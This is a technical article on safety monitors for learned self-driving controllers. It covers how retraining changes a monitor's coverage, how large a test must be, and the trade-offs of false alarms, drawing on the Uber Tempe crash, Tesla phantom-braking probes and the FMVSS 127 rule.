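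The monitor stayed the same throughout and contained no machine learning. It detected obstacles in lidar data, which the controller did not use, and estimated their relative speed from two consecutive measurements. It called for emergency braking when an obstacle came within the braking distance.

The researchers combined 150 starting points, each with a random route through 15 other places in the city, with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. This gave 2,400 scenarios for each of the controller's five stages, or 12,000 runs without the monitor. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each run without the monitor ended at the first crash or at the destination.

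The table gives the results for default traffic and for doubled vehicles, with crash rates per kilometre:

| Training stage | Default: controller alone | Default: coverage | Default: with monitor | Doubled vehicles: controller alone | Doubled vehicles: coverage | Doubled vehicles: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
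| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

The monitor prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage. Training did not always reduce its coverage. Between stages 1 and 2, the controller's own crash rate in default traffic almost halved while coverage stayed at 0.76, so the crash rate with the monitor also almost halved.

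Between stages 2 and 5, the controller improved again, but the car with the monitor crashed more often. Terrosi and colleagues call such results "nasty surprises". In default traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, but coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the crash rate with the monitor rose slightly. With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 controller had 26% fewer crashes than the stage 2 controller when driving alone, but 18% more with the monitor. The crash rate with the monitor also rose by 14% at each of the other two traffic levels.

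With doubled vehicles, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometre with the stage 2 controller and failed to prevent 0.17. With the stage 5 controller, it prevented 0.31 and failed to prevent 0.20. Training between these stages therefore removed many crashes that the monitor was already preventing, but added a few that it did not prevent.

Using the coverage measured at stage 2 to predict the crash rate at stage 5 gives 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

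### How far the results go

Coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points between stages 2 and 5, which is too large a fall to be chance. Each stage had 600 runs at each traffic level. If nearly all of those runs ended in a crash, the margin of error on the difference between two coverage figures is about 5 points.

The rise in the crash rate is less certain. When the number of vehicles was doubled, at most about 150 crashes got past the monitor at stage 2 and 240 at stage 5. Chance alone can change the ratio of two such counts by roughly 20%, so the 18% increase is weak evidence by itself. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the increase was 13%, with a margin of error of about 10%. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the car became less safe.

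Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real cars. They present the experiment as proof that such a thing can happen, and several features of it limit what else one can conclude:

- The controller was very immature. Even at stage 5 it crashed every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic, whereas a car that is ready for the road should go many thousands of kilometres between demands.
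- The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds. The test counted any earlier alert as a false alarm, even if it was a correct warning of the coming crash. A monitor that could act on such warnings might have had higher coverage.
- The monitor could not cause crashes, because the replay disconnected it from the brakes the rest of the time. This flatters a monitor that raised false alarms in up to 1% of simulation steps, often enough to brake many times an hour on a real road.
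- The five stages came from one training run of one controller, so they give no idea how often training has this effect.

The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with better-trained controllers and several training runs. No later study appears to have done so. Later studies have tested monitors on much more capable networks, but they usually used only one version of the controller and so cannot show how coverage changes with training.

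In a related experiment, *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) changed the vehicle under a learned controller but left the monitor unchanged. Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle had weak brakes or was heavy, because the monitor still used the old stopping distance. Correcting the monitor's figures eliminated the collisions, but also made it intervene more often when the brakes were weak. This monitor became less effective because its domain model was out of date, whereas in the CARLA experiment the domain model was as good as before but the controller was making different mistakes.

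One exception is a monitor that can prevent every crash of a certain kind, however the controller drives. Retraining cannot reduce its coverage of that kind of crash. The corrected monitor's guarantee for stationary obstacles under a speed cap comes close to this, as long as its assumptions hold. But it covers only one kind of crash, and retraining can still change how many of the car's demands are of that kind.

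### Easy and hard demands

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a safer controller can make the car less safe. Suppose demands are either easy or hard. The monitor prevents the crash in 95% of easy demands, such as a slow vehicle straight ahead, but in only 10% of hard ones, such as a vehicle coming fast from the side.

Before further training, the controller produces 8 easy and 2 hard demands per million kilometres. The monitor misses 5% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, so the crash rate is

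$$8 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.90 = 2.2$$

per million kilometres. Training then cuts the easy demands to 0.8 but raises the hard ones to 3:

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.90 = 2.74.$$

The controller alone has improved by 62%, with demands falling from 10 to 3.8, but the car crashes 25% more often. If the number of hard demands had stayed at 2, the crash rate would have fallen to 1.84.

| Per million km | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands | Coverage | Crashes |
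|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 10 | 78% | 2.2 |
| After training, more hard demands | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 28% | 2.74 |
| After training, same hard demands | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 34% | 1.84 |

In the last row, coverage has dropped by more than half even though the car is safer than before. Coverage should be expected to fall when a controller learns to avoid the mistakes that its monitor is good at catching, so a fall is not in itself a sign of danger. Crashes rise only if training also adds enough hard demands, which in this example means bringing them above 2.4 per million kilometres. Engineers need to measure the crashes that remain after the monitor has acted, because they could reject a good update if they tracked only coverage, or accept a bad one if they tracked only the controller's own crash rate.

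Ordinary training could place more hard demands on the monitor. For example, a controller that waits at every junction may learn to pull out into smaller gaps. It might then have fewer minor collisions in queues but more collisions with fast traffic from the side.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether coverage would fall further if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the controller. This seems likely, because penalising alerts trains the network to avoid only the situations the monitor recognises. The car could still become safer, but most of the remaining dangerous situations would be ones the monitor has difficulty recognising.

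### Popov and Strigini's theory

The idea behind the CARLA experiment predates the current generation of self-driving cars. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied programs in which one component does the work and a simpler checker looks for errors in the result. They argued that coverage is a property of the checker and the main component together, although they noted that engineers often speak of it as a property of the checker alone.

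Their example is a program that calculates $\sin x$ for values of $x$ between 0 and 2. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1 or noticeably greater than $x$, since the sine of a positive number is never greater than the number itself. The same checker would catch every error of a faulty version that always answers 2 (100% coverage) but none of the errors of a version that always answers 0 (zero coverage).

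Popov and Strigini's formula for coverage, put in terms of driving, is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)\,C(x)}{\sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)}.$$

Here $Q(x)$ is how often a situation $x$ comes up, $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the controller would crash in it without the monitor, and $C(x)$ is the probability that the monitor would prevent that crash. Retraining the controller changes $\theta(x)$, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so coverage can change even if $C(x)$ stays the same in every situation.

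The formula also exposes a mistake that is easy to make in a test programme. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time following traffic, where the monitor would prevent 95% of crashes, and 10% at junctions, where it would prevent 10%. Weighting these figures by driving time gives

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 86.5\%.$$

But if half of the controller's demands occur at junctions, the true coverage is 52.5%. Coverage should be weighted by share of demands, not by share of driving time. Popov and Strigini prove that weighting by driving time can overstate or understate coverage, so engineers cannot treat the result as a cautious estimate.

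They also identify the only kind of change to the main component that is certain not to make the whole system less safe, which is one where the new version never fails where the old one succeeded. In conventional software, a programmer who fixes one bug can at least try to show that the fix affects nothing else. The developers of a learned controller have no comparable way to show that they have added no new failures, because training adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations.

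### How many demands a test needs

Suppose the monitor's coverage is $c$. The probability that it prevents $n$ independent crashes in a row is $c^n$. If $c^n$ is below 5%, a run of $n$ demands without a miss supports a coverage of at least $c$ with 95% confidence. The required number is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln c} \approx \frac{3}{1-c}.$$

About 300 demands without a miss support a coverage of 99%, and about 3,000 support 99.9%. If the monitor misses any, the test has to be longer:

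| Coverage to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A monitor whose true coverage only just meets the 99.9% target will probably fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must miss no more than about one demand in 28,000 on average. Designers who expect a few misses should plan a longer test from the start, because extending the test whenever the monitor misses something invalidates the confidence figure.

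These numbers also assume independent demands. Three thousand small variations on one cut-in may amount to little more than a single demand, repeated.

On the road, a controller with one demand every 10,000 hours would take 30 million hours to produce 3,000 demands. The complete car would have to drive just as long without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the target of $10^{-7}$ crashes per hour. The two times would match for a better controller too, because it could meet the target with a less effective monitor, which takes fewer demands to test, but it would take proportionally longer to produce each demand. Measuring coverage therefore saves no driving unless engineers have a faster way to produce demands.

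Popov and Strigini describe when a faster way to measure coverage is legitimate. To find out how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to more intense radiation of the same type. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to think their mix changes, so the measured coverage should hold in normal use. Deliberately inserting software bugs does not support the same conclusion, because even if the inserted bugs look typical, the checker's success against them may be unrelated to its success against the bugs the program really has.

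Simulating ordinary traffic at very large scale is closest to the radiation test, because the controller makes its own mistakes in roughly the proportions it would on the road. Ten thousand simulated cars running at normal speed could drive 30 million hours in about four months. The accuracy of the result would depend on the simulator, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulated and real environments differ significantly. A simulator that leaves out running pedestrians or the effect of spray on lidar will give the monitor the wrong mix of demands.

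Staging dangerous situations is quicker but closer to inserting bugs. The Perception Simplex experiment injected faults and showed that the monitor could respond to missing obstacles, but not what share of Apollo's real demands such obstacles cause. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned monitor that triggers braking reduced a driving network's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The tests used simulated stationary, side and frontal scenarios designed to be dangerous. The result is encouraging for those three types, but coverage in normal driving would depend on how often the network gets into each.

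Engineers can still use staged tests if they keep the kinds of demand separate. They measure coverage for each kind, estimate how often the current controller produces that kind, and add up the crashes that remain. In the calculation with easy and hard demands, the easy ones contribute 0.04 crashes per million kilometres after training and the hard ones contribute 2.7. Thousands more tests of braking behind a slow vehicle would barely affect the estimate. The engineers would learn far more by finding out whether the controller produces 2 hard demands per million kilometres or 3.

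To sort the monitor's failures into kinds, researchers have to examine them one by one. Hiratsuka and colleagues did this by hand for the 12 collisions that remained in the first set of runs. In six, the obstacle was about 2 metres to the side and entered the strip that the brake monitored too late or not at all. These six resulted from the researchers' decision to narrow the strip to avoid needless braking. Two other collisions involved road users coming from the side or from behind on the left. In two low-speed collisions, the distance estimate had stopped updating properly, and in the last two, the car braked too late or did not stop completely.

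Whatever the method, the demands have to come from the controller that will drive the car. A set of 3,000 recorded crashes from last year's version is still useful for finding faults in the monitor, but it contains last year's mixture of easy and hard demands. After an update, the engineers have to collect a new set before quoting a coverage figure.

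## Keeping false alarms and abrupt braking acceptable

Coverage counts only the crashes that a monitor prevents, so designers can raise it by making the monitor brake more readily. To decide how readily it should brake, they need to check whether an intervention reduces expected harm, including any harm from the braking itself. They also need to know whether passengers, the drivers behind and regulators will tolerate it, because these groups may reject even a monitor that clearly reduces expected harm.

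### When braking reduces expected harm

Let $p$ be the probability that the car will crash if the monitor does nothing, $H$ the harm of that crash and $e$ the intervention effectiveness. Let $B$ be the average harm that an emergency stop does, mainly through collisions from behind and injuries to passengers. Without braking, the expected harm is $pH$. With braking, it is $B + p(1-e)H$. Braking is therefore the better choice when

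$$p > \frac{B}{eH}.$$

Suppose that $B$ is 1/500 of $H$, as it would be if one emergency stop in 50 led to a rear-end collision a tenth as harmful as the crash the monitor is meant to prevent. With an effectiveness of 0.8, the threshold is $1/(500 \times 0.8)$, or 0.25%, so the monitor should brake even if 399 out of 400 such stops would be unnecessary.

Now suppose the controller produces one demand every 10,000 km, and the monitor recognises 95% of demands and raises a false alarm every 1,000 km. In 10,000 km there are on average 0.95 needed interventions and 10 false alarms, so the needed share is

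$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 10} \approx 9\%.$$

That is about 35 times the threshold. Over the same distance, the monitor prevents 0.76 crashes and all its braking does as much harm as 0.02 crashes, so it easily passes the first test.

Passengers would see it differently, because 91% of the emergency stops would be needless. A robotaxi that drives 300 km a day would make about two such stops a week, and a fleet of a thousand would make 300 a day.

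The numbers are invented, but the calculation also shows what happens when the controller improves. Its demands become rarer while the false alarms continue, so the share of interventions that are needed falls. The last column gives the false-alarm rate above which the monitor does more harm than good:

| Distance between demands | Needed share, with one false alarm per 1,000 km | Highest false-alarm rate that passes the first test |
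|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 8.7% | One per 26 km |
| 100,000 km | 0.94% | One per 260 km |
| 480,000 km | 0.20% | One per 1,300 km |
| 4.8 million km | 0.02% | One per 13,000 km |

The monitor fails even the first test with the controller in the third row, which has one demand every 10,000 hours at 30 mph. A false-alarm rate that is harmless during early testing can make a mature car more dangerous, even though the monitor is unchanged.

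An average over all interventions can also hide a type of alert that does more harm than good. If only one in 5,000 alerts for overhanging branches involved a real obstacle, the monitor should not brake hard in response to those alerts, even if 9% of all its interventions were needed.

The harm of braking varies too. If another car is following closely, $B$ might be 1/20 of $H$, which raises the threshold to about 6%. If the road behind is empty, the threshold could be far below 0.25%. The monitor could use a rear-facing lidar to detect which case applies, without any machine learning.

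Nobody has a good general figure for $B$. The simulations by Hiratsuka and colleagues produced extra rear-end collisions, so a designer can't assume that $B$ is close to zero, although simulated drivers may react better or worse than real ones.

### From alerts per step to stops per hour

Research papers often report false alarms as a share of simulation steps, which makes them look rarer than they are. In the CARLA experiment, Terrosi and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 0.004 to 0.010 per safe step, meaning a step in which the car did not need the monitor. The simulation ran at ten steps a second, so these rates amount to one step with a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds of safe driving.

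The car would not stop separately for each of these alerts, because they come in clusters. If the monitor mistakes a bush for an obstacle in the car's path, it will probably raise an alert at every step until the car has passed. Terrosi and colleagues did not report how long the clusters lasted. If each lasted one second, the rates would correspond to between 14 and 36 clusters per hour, and if each lasted five seconds, to between 3 and 7.

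Even 3 false alarms an hour is far too many. The simulated car could not exceed 50 km/h, so it would have at least one every 17 km or so, about 60 times the rate in the invented example. The monitor would still pass the first test, but only because the controller it monitored crashed every few kilometres.

Some of these alerts may have been correct early warnings. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by logging episodes instead of steps, and recording how long each episode lasted and what the controller did next.

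The false-alarm rate also depended on the controller. With default traffic, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.008 throughout training. With twice as many vehicles, it rose from 0.004 at the first stage to 0.010 at the fourth, then fell to 0.008. Terrosi and colleagues mention that a controller may learn bold manoeuvres during training that it would complete safely, but that prompt the monitor to brake hard in traffic. Engineers therefore have to measure false alarms again after retraining, as they do with coverage.

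### The Uber crash in Tempe

Designers can go wrong by suppressing too many false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

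Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they built in a one-second delay they called action suppression. During the delay, the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually instead of braking fully to soften the impact. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

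Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead of the car when the delay began. If the car had started to brake at once, it would have hit her at about 27 mph, with roughly half the energy of the actual impact, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear. This rough calculation assumes that the brakes would have needed 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared.

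The delay was so harmful because it began when the software recognised the emergency. A one-second check that something solid was on the road, started at the first detection, would have ended 4.6 seconds before impact. The software would still have had to work out that she was moving into the car's lane, but it would have had a confirmed obstacle and several seconds of movement to work with.

The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled whenever the automated system was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no way to choose between their braking commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo ran these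 simulations itself, they suggest that a simple independent monitor already fitted to the car might well have saved her.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks. Uber later removed the delay and kept the Volvo system on during automated driving.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas and lorries

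The largest public record of needless braking concerns driver-assistance systems. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that slowed suddenly on clear roads, a problem owners called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the investigation, lists 354 complaints from a population of an estimated 416,000 cars. Some owners said their cars did this repeatedly in a single drive.

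NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the investigation by then covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports. In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead in its lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The investigators identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

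Some of the data fitted Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and complaints to NHTSA eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

The braking came from cruise control and the more advanced automated driving features, not from the separate emergency braking system, but the case still shows that the two tests can give very different results. Tens of thousands of reports without an identified collision suggest that each event did little harm, yet owners objected strongly enough to prompt a four-year investigation and, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, an Australian class action over roughly 10,000 cars.

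The outcome might not be the same for a monitor in a driverless car. The Teslas slowed without stopping, and a driver could press the accelerator. A full stop in lane is more dangerous, and a passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't cancel it.

The complaints about Freightliner lorries are closer to this case. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, and some lorries stopped completely in their lane. Land Line's *NHTSA* reported that the investigation was still open in late November 2026. Drivers had also told regulators about false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend.

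### What passengers and following drivers accept

Complaints show that people dislike needless braking, but not how much of it they would accept. That depends partly on how hard the car brakes. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1977) found that most of the experiments it reviewed put the acceptable range for public transport at about 0.11 to 0.15 g, where 1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A monitor that brakes at 6 metres per second squared reaches 0.61 g, about four times the upper figure. Even the gentler setting of 4 metres per second squared is 0.41 g. People strapped into car seats can tolerate harder braking than bus passengers, but an emergency stop is still far from comfortable.

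The effect of a needless alarm also depends on whether people can see a reason for it. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) used a driving simulator to compare warnings that had no apparent cause with warnings about a real situation that turned out to be harmless. Warnings without an apparent cause reduced drivers' trust and made them less likely to respond to later ones. Unnecessary warnings with a visible cause increased trust and made drivers more likely to respond.

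If passengers react the same way, they may forgive a car that brakes for a cyclist who wobbles towards its lane, but not one that brakes for steam. A geometric monitor will produce many alarms like the one for steam. But neither study involved driverless cars, so the comparison is only suggestive. An operator could test whether passengers do react this way by asking them to rate their trip after each stop and comparing the ratings with the recorded cause of the stop.

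The main risk for drivers behind is that they can't stop in time. Terrosi and colleagues write that some autonomous vehicles were frequently hit from behind after braking hard in road tests. Drivers often anticipate braking because they can see a red light or a queue beyond the car in front. When that car brakes for something that isn't there, its brake lights are their only warning.

### The American rule on false activation

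Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127, is the US rule that will require automatic emergency braking on new cars. It includes two tests for needless braking, which eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text of the rule, describes in detail:

- The car drives at 80 km/h (50 mph) over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick.
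- The car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars, with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels.

Testers run each test with and without a driver pressing the brake pedal. The system fails if it adds a peak deceleration of 0.25 g or more to what the driver's braking would produce, so it can brake slightly for no reason and still pass. In the Tesla complaints, a loss of 10 mph over three seconds averages 0.15 g, which might be within the limit, but a loss of 20 mph in two seconds averages 0.46 g, which would exceed it.

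These tests target known weaknesses of driver assistance, such as radar that mistakes flat metal for a stopped car. A monitor that uses lidar geometry would probably pass both tests, because a 25-millimetre plate is too low for it to detect as an obstacle, and a car 1.9 metres wide has 1.3 metres to spare on either side. It might still brake for spray, steam or a branch. The test conditions exclude rain and fog, and the car never passes under a bridge or sign.

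Two staged situations also cannot establish a rate of false alarms per kilometre, so developers have to measure it by driving. If a monitor raises no false alarm in 3,000 km, this supports a rate below one per 1,000 km with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one per 13,000 km, the highest acceptable rate for the best controller in the table, takes 39,000 km without a false alarm, which five cars could drive in a month. The monitor can run with its output disconnected from the brakes, so nobody is at risk. The routes and weather need to match those of the eventual service, because a month of driving in sunshine would reveal little about false alarms caused by spray.

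The rule also limits when manufacturers can let drivers switch off emergency braking. One exception applies when another active vehicle system would interfere with it. That wording might allow a developer to disable the factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving, as Uber did, although regulators or courts could read it more narrowly.

FMVSS 127 remains in dispute. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and left it largely unchanged after carmakers petitioned against it. The carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts that proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation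 Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound settled. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

The dispute is partly about false alarms. The rule requires cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, citing Reuters, reported that John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' association, said the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers unless it was substantially changed.

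He has a commercial interest in a weaker rule, but the complaint has a physical basis. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it has to trigger the brakes 1.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle at 50 km/h. At 80 km/h this rises to 1.7 seconds, when a driver is more likely to be about to steer round the obstacle. However, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay to the rule unnecessary.

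### What the remedies cost in coverage

Better sensors and maps can remove false alarms without making the monitor less responsive to real hazards. Many other remedies prevent needless braking by making the monitor ignore some real hazards or respond to them later. Hiratsuka and colleagues, for example, made this trade-off when they narrowed the strip of road that their braking system monitored.

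A persistence filter stops the monitor from acting until it has detected an obstacle several times in a row. If droplets produced a false obstacle in one lidar rotation out of 1,000, independently each time, requiring two detections in a row would cut the rate to one in a million. Steam above a manhole lingers from one rotation to the next, so its false detections are not independent and a short filter removes far fewer of them.

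Waiting to confirm an obstacle is more dangerous the closer the obstacle is when it first appears. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the monitor detects a stationary van 60 metres ahead, it can confirm the van over several sensor rotations and still brake in time. But if a pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead, waiting another 0.2 seconds for two more rotations raises the energy of the impact from about a third of its unbraked value to more than half.

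A fixed delay also lowers the safe speed. With the coarse lidar and the slower braking figures, a one-second delay like Uber's would reduce it from 14.2 metres per second (32 mph) to 9.9 (22 mph). Designers can avoid much of this reduction by starting confirmation at first detection, and by skipping confirmation when the obstacle is already within stopping distance. The monitor would still raise false alarms for nearby steam, because there is no time to confirm them.

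**Graded braking.** The monitor can also brake gently at first, and brake hard only if the danger remains. Gentle braking does less harm, so a lower probability of a crash justifies it. If the alarm clears after one second of braking at 2 metres per second squared, a car that was travelling at 50 km/h will have slowed only to about 43 km/h.

The gentle phase also gives following drivers time to react. In the earlier example, a car 10 metres behind ran into one that braked at 8 metres per second squared from 50 km/h. If the front car brakes at 2 for the first second, and then both cars brake at 8, they stop nearly 6 metres apart. This is optimistic, because real drivers may respond to gentle braking by braking gently themselves.

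The monitor has to start braking earlier if it brakes gently at first. From 50 km/h, stopping takes about 20 metres with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. Adding the gentle second increases this to 29 metres, which is beyond the guaranteed range of the coarse lidar. If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 20 metres away and then began gently, the car would hit it at about 10 metres per second. Graded braking therefore suits obstacles that the monitor detects early. For the rest, the monitor needs to brake hard immediately.

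Instead of braking immediately, the monitor can warn the controller and give it a second to respond. Under FMVSS 127, human drivers similarly receive a warning before the car brakes automatically. The controller may be able to change lanes or slow more smoothly than the monitor could. If the controller was already about to brake, the passengers won't notice the alarm.

Warning the controller before braking does not reduce the monitor's coverage, as long as the monitor still brakes at its own deadline regardless of the controller's response. At 50 km/h, one second of warning increases the distance at which the monitor must detect an obstacle by 14 metres, to about 34 metres. Letting the controller cancel the intervention by reporting that the obstacle is only steam would remove many false alarms, but the monitor could then no longer protect anyone whom the controller had wrongly classified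 as harmless.

If the developers give the controller the monitor's rule, the controller can plan a path that does not trigger an intervention. With the first set of braking figures for the RSS rule, the monitor requires a gap of 22.8 metres behind a car at 50 km/h. A controller that aims for exactly that gap will cross the limit whenever the car ahead slows slightly. Aiming for 26 metres leaves room for small changes without emergency braking, but it makes the trip slower and encourages other drivers to cut in.

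The monitor is as ready to act as before, so the car loses no protection even if measured coverage falls. Planning of this kind prevents interventions caused by the controller's own driving, including bold manoeuvres that would have ended safely. It doesn't prevent interventions caused by steam or a low branch unless the controller also receives the monitor's detections. With that information, the controller can slow down early or replan its path, and the monitor can keep its full authority to brake.

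## Letting the monitor use machine learning

A monitor that relies on lidar geometry cannot recognise a school bus, and it brakes for steam. Learned perception could help with both. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but slow it only slightly for a moving vehicle. A monitor with only a laser has to stop for both, whereas one with a camera and a neural network can usually distinguish them. The network might also recognise a red light from far enough away for the car to brake gently.

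A designer who lets the monitor use machine learning gives up conventional verification. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between monitors that engineers might be able to assure, but whose interventions are crude and perhaps unacceptable, and monitors that passengers might accept but nobody can assure. An unassured monitor can still prevent many crashes, though how many depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the controller.

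### How shared errors cancel the benefit

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes the controller and the monitor fail together. Low sun can blind two cameras at once. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognise a person lying in the road, because the recordings showed nobody in that position. Networks trained on separate recordings may still share errors. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers need so much training data that they often have another AI system label it, and two networks could both learn that system's mistakes.

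Suppose a share $\beta$ of demands comes from causes that also disable the monitor, and the monitor misses a share $m$ of the rest. Then

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \bigl(\beta + (1-\beta)\,m\bigr).$$

For a controller with $10^{-4}$ demands per hour, this gives:

| Demands with a shared cause | Crashes per hour if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Crashes per hour if it misses 1 in 10,000 |
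|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.1% | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1% | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 10% | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

If 1% of demands have a shared cause, the car crashes at about ten times the target rate of $10^{-7}$. Making the monitor ten times better on the other demands hardly changes the crash rate.

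According to Bloomfield and Rushby, there is no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, for much the same reason that test driving cannot establish very low crash rates. Engineers can, however, detect signs of dependence. Suppose they show both systems the same 10,000 pedestrians, and each system misses 100. If the misses were independent, both systems would miss about one pedestrian in common. If they miss 20 in common, the monitor misses 1% of all pedestrians but 20% of those that the controller misses, and only the 20% matters for coverage. Even if the monitor detected all 100 pedestrians that the controller missed, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate for such pedestrians is below 3%, far from the one in 1,000 that the target requires.

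The scenes that are hard for both systems may also be missing from the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels, as in the Cruise crash. Developers also seem to keep finding new cases of this kind as they collect more data.

### Borrowing the controller's lane estimates

*Synergistic Simplex*, published by Bansal and colleagues in May 2026, lets a verified monitor use one learned output under strict conditions. The monitor, Perception Simplex, finds obstacles by lidar geometry. It now also receives the controller's learned estimate of where the lanes are, so it does not have to stop the car for an obstacle beside the car's path.

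The paper represents the driving software as a network of functions in which a fault can spread from one function to any other that depends on it. Whether the monitor may use a function's output depends on how that function relates to the controller's obstacle detector, which the monitor is there to guard:

- *Upstream* functions feed the obstacle detector, directly or through other functions. Software that prepares the sensor data is an example. The monitor may not use them.
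- *Downstream* functions, such as the planner, depend on the detector's output. The monitor may not use these either, because that would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.
- *Independent* functions neither feed the detector nor depend on it. The monitor may use them, and Bansal and colleagues place lane detection in this group.

The theorems compare how likely a fault is to make the car's final command unsafe. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error makes the command unsafe, and $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when there is no monitor. Let $f_3$ be the probability that a lane error makes the monitor fail.

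| What has failed | No monitor | Perception Simplex | With lane estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | $f_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | $f_1$ | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
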